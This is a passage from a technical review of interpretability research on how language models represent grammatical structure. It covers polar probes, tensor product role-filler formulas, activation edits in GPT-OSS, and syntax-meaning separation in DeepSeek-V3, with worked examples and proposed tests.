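*Irreflexive and Hierarchical Relations as Translations*, a 2013 paper on databases of facts, proposed storing each relation as one fixed step, as an exact polar code does. This idea has well-known limits. The order of the steps makes no difference, so a child's maternal grandfather and paternal grandmother would land on the same point. Two brothers of the same person would also share a point, like two adjectives on one noun, because the same step from the same place always ends in the same place.

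Diego-Simón and colleagues say that such graphs need a curved space. Curvature is one solution, but the order of steps can also matter in flat space if a relation can rotate as well as shift. Turning left and then walking forward leads to a different place from walking forward and then turning left. *STaR* (Li and Yang, 2022) compares methods for storing facts and finds that fixed steps fail on relations whose order matters, while combining steps with rotations handles them without curvature. Relations with many members on one side also need scaling or projection. The fixed step is therefore more of an obstacle for family trees than the flatness of the space.

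Metro maps fail because the length of a ride differs from straight-line distance. If lines A and B cross at right angles, a ride from two stops out on A to two stops out on B is four stops long, but the distance between its endpoints is √8, or about 2.8. Two stations three stops apart on line A are at a distance of 3, so distance doesn't even rank the two rides correctly by length. The conflict is worse if the lines meet again two stops later on both, because two A steps must then equal two B steps and the labels can't have different directions.

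Objects arranged like that crossing have the same mismatch between path length and distance, so the ordered variables always fit exactly but the spatial layouts do not. The probe's moderate success on family trees and metro maps suggests that a polar code can hold among close neighbours even when it can't for the whole graph.

### A general code with separate users

If family relations and the positions of physical objects have the same geometry as grammatical subjects and objects, then finding that geometry in syntax is not evidence of anything specific to grammar. The geometry even suits spatial relations better than grammatical ones. Only one object can be immediately left of another, and a step left followed by a step right should lead back to the start, but the links in a dependency tree have neither property.

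But a shared format doesn't determine what a state represents. A computer may store prices and temperatures as the same kind of number, and the prices are still prices because of what they track and how the program uses them. Similarly, a model could have a general method of encoding relations and use it for grammar among other things. The encoding would be grammatical if it followed grammatical links even when word order and meaning suggested different ones, and if it controlled grammatical choices.

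Social interactions show that the semantic code at least differs from the code for grammatical subjects. "The pilot follows the teacher" and "The teacher is followed by the pilot" describe the same relation with different grammatical subjects, and the probe had to give both the same arrow.

Diego-Simón and colleagues also mapped the label vectors of the five domains back into the model's space and found that they lay in largely separate subspaces. This separation would be expected by chance, because two random planes in 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.0005 on their overlap scale from 0 to 1. The informative result is the clear overlap between spatial layouts and ordered variables. Both involve order along a line, so the model may reuse part of one code for the other.

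Older evidence from BERT-large gives a stronger reason to think that syntax has its own subspace. Limisiewicz and Mareček's distance probe recovered the hierarchy of word meanings almost as well as syntax, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.84 respectively. When they fitted both tasks together, the two tasks shared no directions, whereas random sets of directions of the same size would have shared about 16. But that hierarchy consists of general knowledge about words, not relations described in a particular text.

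The 2026 study measured overlap only among its five domains, not with the probe for syntax, so a direct comparison is missing. Its lists of names would suit such a comparison. In "James, Joseph, and Amelia", Universal Dependencies links the later names to "James" however the three people are related, so a model that represents both the grammar and the family needs two different layouts for the same three words. Researchers could fit both probes to the model's activations on these lists and measure the overlap, then steer along "father of" and check whether verb agreement changes.

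## Replacing activations with explicit role and filler formulas

A probe can succeed by reading a small part of an activation, which doesn't show what the rest contains or whether the model depends on it. McCoy and colleagues set a harder test by writing a formula for the whole activation, replacing the activation with the formula's output, and checking whether the model still gives the right answer. Their formula multiplies each word by its role, whereas the polar code gets a word's position by adding a fixed step for the label to the position of the word's head.

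### Multiplying words by roles

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, one of McCoy's co-authors, introduced the formula in 1987 and published a longer account of it in 1990. This "tensor product representation" treats a sentence as a set of fillers, here words, each paired with a role such as subject. Every filler has a vector *f* and every role has a vector *r*. Multiplying each number in *f* by each number in *r* gives a table, the tensor product *f* ⊗ *r*. The sum of these tables is the code for the sentence:

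$$T = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

For "cats chase dogs", suppose that "cats" is (2, 1), "dogs" is (1, 3), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (1, 1). (The example omits the verb, because role vectors with two numbers allow only two independent roles.) The code is then:

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{cats as subject}}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\3&3\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{dogs as object}}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\4&3\end{pmatrix}$$

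"Dogs chase cats" gives a different table, with rows (3, 2) and (4, 1). Adding the two word vectors would give (3, 4) for both sentences.

Recovering a word from the table is called unbinding. Finding the subject requires a vector whose dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role, which here is (1, −1). Its dot product with the first row of the table is 3 − 1 = 2, and with the second row 4 − 3 = 1, which gives (2, 1), or "cats". The same vector recovers "dogs" from the other sentence. Every role has an unbinding vector as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Since unbinding is linear, a later layer of a network could do it easily.

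A network's activations needn't look like such a table, so McCoy and colleagues also allow a linear map *W* and a constant shift *b*:

$$h \approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

### Fitting the formula to a network

Their method, DISCOVER, starts with a list of possible roles chosen by the researchers. It then learns the filler vectors, the role vectors, *W* and *b* that bring the formula's output as close as possible to the network's activations. The researchers then replace the activations with that output and count how often the network still answers correctly.

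They first tried this on small networks trained to reverse lists of letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the networks kept at least 99.98% accuracy in all ten runs. Defining a letter's role by its two neighbours worked less well, even though it gave the formula 729 roles instead of 21. A good fit therefore depends on more than the number of trainable weights.

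McCoy and colleagues point out several limits. A successful formula contains everything the network relies on, but it may contain more. If a network recorded only positions from the left, a formula that used positions from both ends would still fit it perfectly. The formula describes the activations, not how the network computes them. It also doesn't identify one particular code, because several other ways of multiplying fillers and roles are special cases of a tensor product followed by a linear map.

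### Word order at the full stop

For language models, they began with the activation at the full stop, the first token that can contain information about the whole sentence. They studied GPT-2-XL, Pythia-12B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 13B, Qwen3-14B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 27B. For each model, they trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from that one activation, then gave this network the formula's output in place of the activation.

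With subject, verb and object as roles, the network reconstructed every sentence of the form "The spy helped the poet". But the subject is always the second word there, so this doesn't show that the roles are grammatical. The team therefore used sentences with passives, relative clauses and other variations. They compared roles based on a word's position from both ends of the sentence with roles based on the path of dependency labels from the word to the root, such as "adjective of the subject of the main verb".

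The positional roles did substantially better, and still did better when the team trained new networks to output a syntax tree instead of the sentence. McCoy and colleagues conclude that activations at full stops mainly store word order. Other tokens may store more syntax, and structural and polar probes read the activations of the words themselves.

The network often reconstructed sentences more accurately from the formula's output than from the real activations. For GPT-OSS's middle layer, it reconstructed 71% of sentences from the activations and 96% from the formula. McCoy and colleagues infer that language models approximate a symbolic structure and that the formula removes the noise. But the formula is given every word and its correct position, so its output can include details that the real activations have lost.

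### Language tasks in GPT-OSS

The network that read the full stops was not part of any language model, so those results don't show what the models use. To test that, the team gave GPT-OSS six tasks, three of them grammatical: making a sentence passive, changing its verbs from past to present, and turning it into a yes/no question. They replaced the activations with formulas at every layer, for all tokens that could differ between prompts. Each token's formula included that token and all the earlier ones.

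The best roles came from the structure of the task. For the three language tasks, these were grammatical positions such as "adjective modifying the object". With roles based on task structure, GPT-OSS stayed within 2.36 percentage points of its normal accuracy on every task.

| Task | Normal accuracy (%) | Number of positional roles | Number of task-based roles | Accuracy with two unseen pairs (%) |
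|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 94 | 993 | 1,130 | 100 |
| Present tense | over 96 | 993 | 1,130 | 100 |
| Yes/no question | over 96 | 1,038 | 1,283 | 100 |
| Arithmetic | over 96 | 94 | 185 | 43 |
| Logical syllogisms | 76 | 1,956 | 1,772 | 94 |
| Running Python code | over 96 | 1,329 | 3,771 | 100 |

On the language tasks, a smaller set of positional roles did almost as well as the grammatical ones, so this comparison alone is weak evidence for grammar. The researchers assigned the grammatical roles using their own parsing rules, so the result shows that GPT-OSS can work from activations in which the subject is already marked, but not how it identifies the subject on its own.

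### Moving "clever" to another noun

Because the formula is a sum, one can change a single word's role by subtracting one term and adding another. To turn "The clever doctor helped the lawyer" into "The doctor helped the clever lawyer", the edit is:

$$h' = h - W(\text{clever} \otimes \text{subject adjective}) + W(\text{clever} \otimes \text{object adjective})$$

McCoy and colleagues make the corresponding change at every token and layer where the formula includes "clever". The input text stays the same, but GPT-OSS should respond as if the adjective had moved.

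Across 31 types of edit in the six tasks, GPT-OSS gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average. In the present-tense task, the figure was 98.0% for moving adjectives, 89.2% for prepositional phrases and 95.8% for relative clauses. Moving a relative clause can also require a different verb form. If "who helped the lawyer" moves from a singular noun to a plural one, the output should contain "help" instead of "helps". "Helped" is the same for singular and plural nouns, so the right form in the output depends on the clause's new position.

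When the team edited only the word's own activation, replacing one word with another still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new role worked much less well. GPT-OSS thus seems to spread structural information over several tokens, so swapping subject and object in the polar code might require changing later tokens too.

The edits might have changed only a word's position in the sentence, not its grammatical role. To check, the team used pairs of sentences in which the same move in linear order is a different move in the tree:

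| Before | After | Change in role |
|---|---|---|
| The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian | The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian | From a phrase modifying the subject to the object |
| The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian | The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian | From the object to a phrase modifying the object |

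In both cases, "popular" moves from fifth to eighth place. If only linear order mattered, the edit made for one sentence would also work on the other. With prepositional phrases, edits worked 94 to 100% of the time on the sentences they were made for and at most 7% of the time on the others. With relative clauses, the separation was less complete: edits worked 98 to 100% of the time on the sentences they were made for and 0 to 61% of the time on the others.

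Swapped edits could also fail if the model encoded only position. The vector for "object adjective" would be a blend of all the positions where object adjectives had occurred, and two such blends might not be interchangeable. But an edit made from blends should often fail on its own sentence too, and the unswapped edits almost always worked. This is some of the best evidence so far that a model uses grammatical roles, at least in short English sentences built from templates.

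### Words in roles they never had

The formula's success with words in unseen roles is evidence of a systematic code. To judge how strong this evidence is, McCoy and colleagues calculated how often guessing would succeed. If a sentence has *n* words in unseen roles and the code contains no information about where they belong, the best strategy is to order them randomly, which is right with probability 1/*n*!, or 50% for two words and less than 1% for five.

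The formula reached 100% accuracy with two unseen pairs on the language tasks in the table above, but did no better than guessing on arithmetic. For full stops in Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, accuracy with five unseen pairs was 86 to 90%. These figures come from the examples the team used to tune the formula, but separate test examples showed the same pattern.

The full-stop results depended on a penalty that encouraged short filler and role vectors. Without it, accuracy was 0%, because a large enough formula can learn each pairing separately. The team also built an artificial network with an unrelated random vector for every pairing. The formula fitted the pairings it had seen in that network but failed completely on new ones, so success with new pairings requires a systematic code.

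The team used a fixed template for each test to keep hints about the missing pairings out of the training sentences, so each grammatical role always had the same position in the sentence. The results therefore show that GPT-OSS's code combines words and positions freely, but not whether those positions are grammatical roles or places in the word order.

### Averaging sentences in DeepSeek-V3

In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) looked for structure without a formula for roles. They studied DeepSeek-V3, which, at 671 billion parameters, is far larger than the models in most syntax studies. They averaged its activations for sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "We can barely see the stars". Because the sentences differ in meaning, the average *S* should keep mainly the structure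 they share.

They then removed from each sentence vector *X* the part that lies along this average:

$$X' = X - \frac{X \cdot S}{\|S\|^2}\, S$$

They did the same for meaning, with the average of a sentence's translations into six languages. They tested the results by training a linear classifier to identify the sequence of parts of speech, and by checking whether a sentence's paraphrase was among the three sentences closest to it. The table gives the score at the best layer.

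| Average removed | Sequence identified (%) | Paraphrase found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 85 |
| Sentences with the same sequence | 10 | 90 |
| Sentences with a different sequence | 81 | 85 |
| Translations of the sentence | 85 | 66 |
| Translations of a different sentence | 85 | 83 |

Removing the syntactic average nearly eliminated the information about parts of speech and left the paraphrases easy to find. Removing the semantic average had the opposite effect, so the two kinds of information are at least partly separable.

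Acevedo and colleagues also compared which sentences were each other's nearest neighbours. By this measure, removing meaning barely affected syntactic similarity, but removing syntax reduced the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the middle layers. They suggest that meaning depends on syntax more than syntax depends on meaning. The table doesn't show this, since removing syntax slightly improved paraphrase search. However, its scores come from the best layer, which could hide a drop in the middle layers.

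The study provides little evidence about whether the model represents trees. Acevedo and colleagues note that two sentences can have the same parts of speech but different structures. In "I ate the mango with a spoon", the last three words modify the verb, while in "I liked the twist in the plot" they modify a noun. They checked examples and found that most of their sequences had only one structure in practice. Even so, a model that recorded only the part of speech at each position could produce the same results without representing any links between words. Together, the two averages accounted for at most about 40% of the squared length of the sentence vectors in the middle layers, and the team didn't test whether removing them changes the text DeepSeek-V3 writes.

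### Adding or multiplying

Subtracting an average works for a multiplicative code as well as an additive one. In a tensor product with positions as roles, averaging many sentences with the same sequence of word classes replaces each word with the average word of its class. The result is a sum of terms such as "average noun in second place", and this sum is the same for every sentence with that sequence. The DeepSeek-V3 results therefore don't favour either code.

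The polar code and the tensor product differ in what they predict about individual words:

| Change or comparison | Exact polar code | Tensor product |
|---|---|---|
| A noun changes from subject to object of the same verb | Every noun shifts by the same vector | The shift can depend on the noun |
| A whole phrase moves | Every word in it shifts by the same vector | Each word can shift differently |
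| "Old" and "red" in "old red car" | The same point | Different points, because the words differ |

These predictions apply to different parts of the activation, because the polar code describes only the subspace that the probe selects. That subspace could be a linear projection of a tensor product. Suppose every noun's vector ends in 1, so "cats" is (2, 1) and "dogs" is (3, 1). The tensor product of either noun with the subject role is then a matrix whose second row is the subject role's vector. A linear map that keeps only this row discards the noun and leaves the role. If each role's vector equaled its head's role vector plus a fixed step, the map's output would be an exact polar code.

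*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) also supports this possibility by showing that a tensor product produces constant offsets. Replacing "actor" with "chef" as the subject changes the sentence vector by *W*((chef − actor) ⊗ subject), regardless of the rest of the sentence. The paper also shows that a linear probe can perform unbinding. Its formula explained over 90% of the variation in sentence vectors from three models designed to produce them, and over 60% in Qwen3-8B, OLMo 2 13B and GPT-OSS-20B.

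Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found something similar in a small transformer trained on the board game Othello. Earlier probes used a separate direction for each of the three states of each of the 64 squares, 192 in all. Lee and colleagues replaced these with a product of square vectors and state vectors. The new probe matched the earlier probes' 99% accuracy with 56,582 weights instead of 98,304, and edits made with it changed the model's moves as intended. The reduction in weights is weaker evidence of shared structure than it looks, because about four-fifths of it comes from describing three states with two numbers, which would be possible even if the squares had nothing in common.

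DISCOVER could also fit an additive code for a single word. Appending a 1 to every filler and role vector makes their product contain both original vectors separately, so *W* can add them. Addition fails only when one vector has to hold several words, because "cats + subject + dogs + object" doesn't show which noun is the subject. The full-stop results therefore require more than adding words and roles, but they aren't evidence against a polar code for individual words.

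To separate the two codes, one could compare the same nouns in both roles. Let *h*(doctor, subject) be the average activation for "doctor" as a subject, and calculate:

$$D = \big[h(\text{doctor, subject}) - h(\text{doctor, object})\big] - \big[h(\text{nurse, subject}) - h(\text{nurse, object})\big]$$

If the activation is a word vector plus a role vector, the terms cancel and *D* is zero. If it is a linear map *W* of their tensor product, *D* equals *W*((doctor − nurse) ⊗ (subject − object)), which is generally not zero. Other non-additive codes would also give a non-zero *D*, so testing the product formula would require fitting it on some nouns and predicting *D* for others.

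One such alternative is the "onion hypothesis", that a vector's direction encodes what an item is and its length encodes the item's position. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and Renaudin, 2026) tested this hypothesis on speech sounds. It amounts to a product in which each role is a single number, so *D* would point along the difference between "doctor" and "nurse".

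The sentences would have to separate roles from word order. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) did this for who acts and who is acted on, using passives and other constructions to put each noun first in some sentences and second in others. In Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models, a linear probe recovered these roles almost perfectly, even for noun pairs left out of its training. The roles must therefore have a component shared across nouns, as the polar code requires. But in a passive sentence the one who acts isn't the grammatical subject, so a test of syntax would need sentences such as "It was the nurse that the doctor helped", where the subject comes after the object.

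If *D* were zero inside the polar subspace and matched the product outside it, the model would have both a shared code for roles and a code specific to each word. Swapping subject and object in one part at a time, then asking the model who helped whom, would show which code it relies on.
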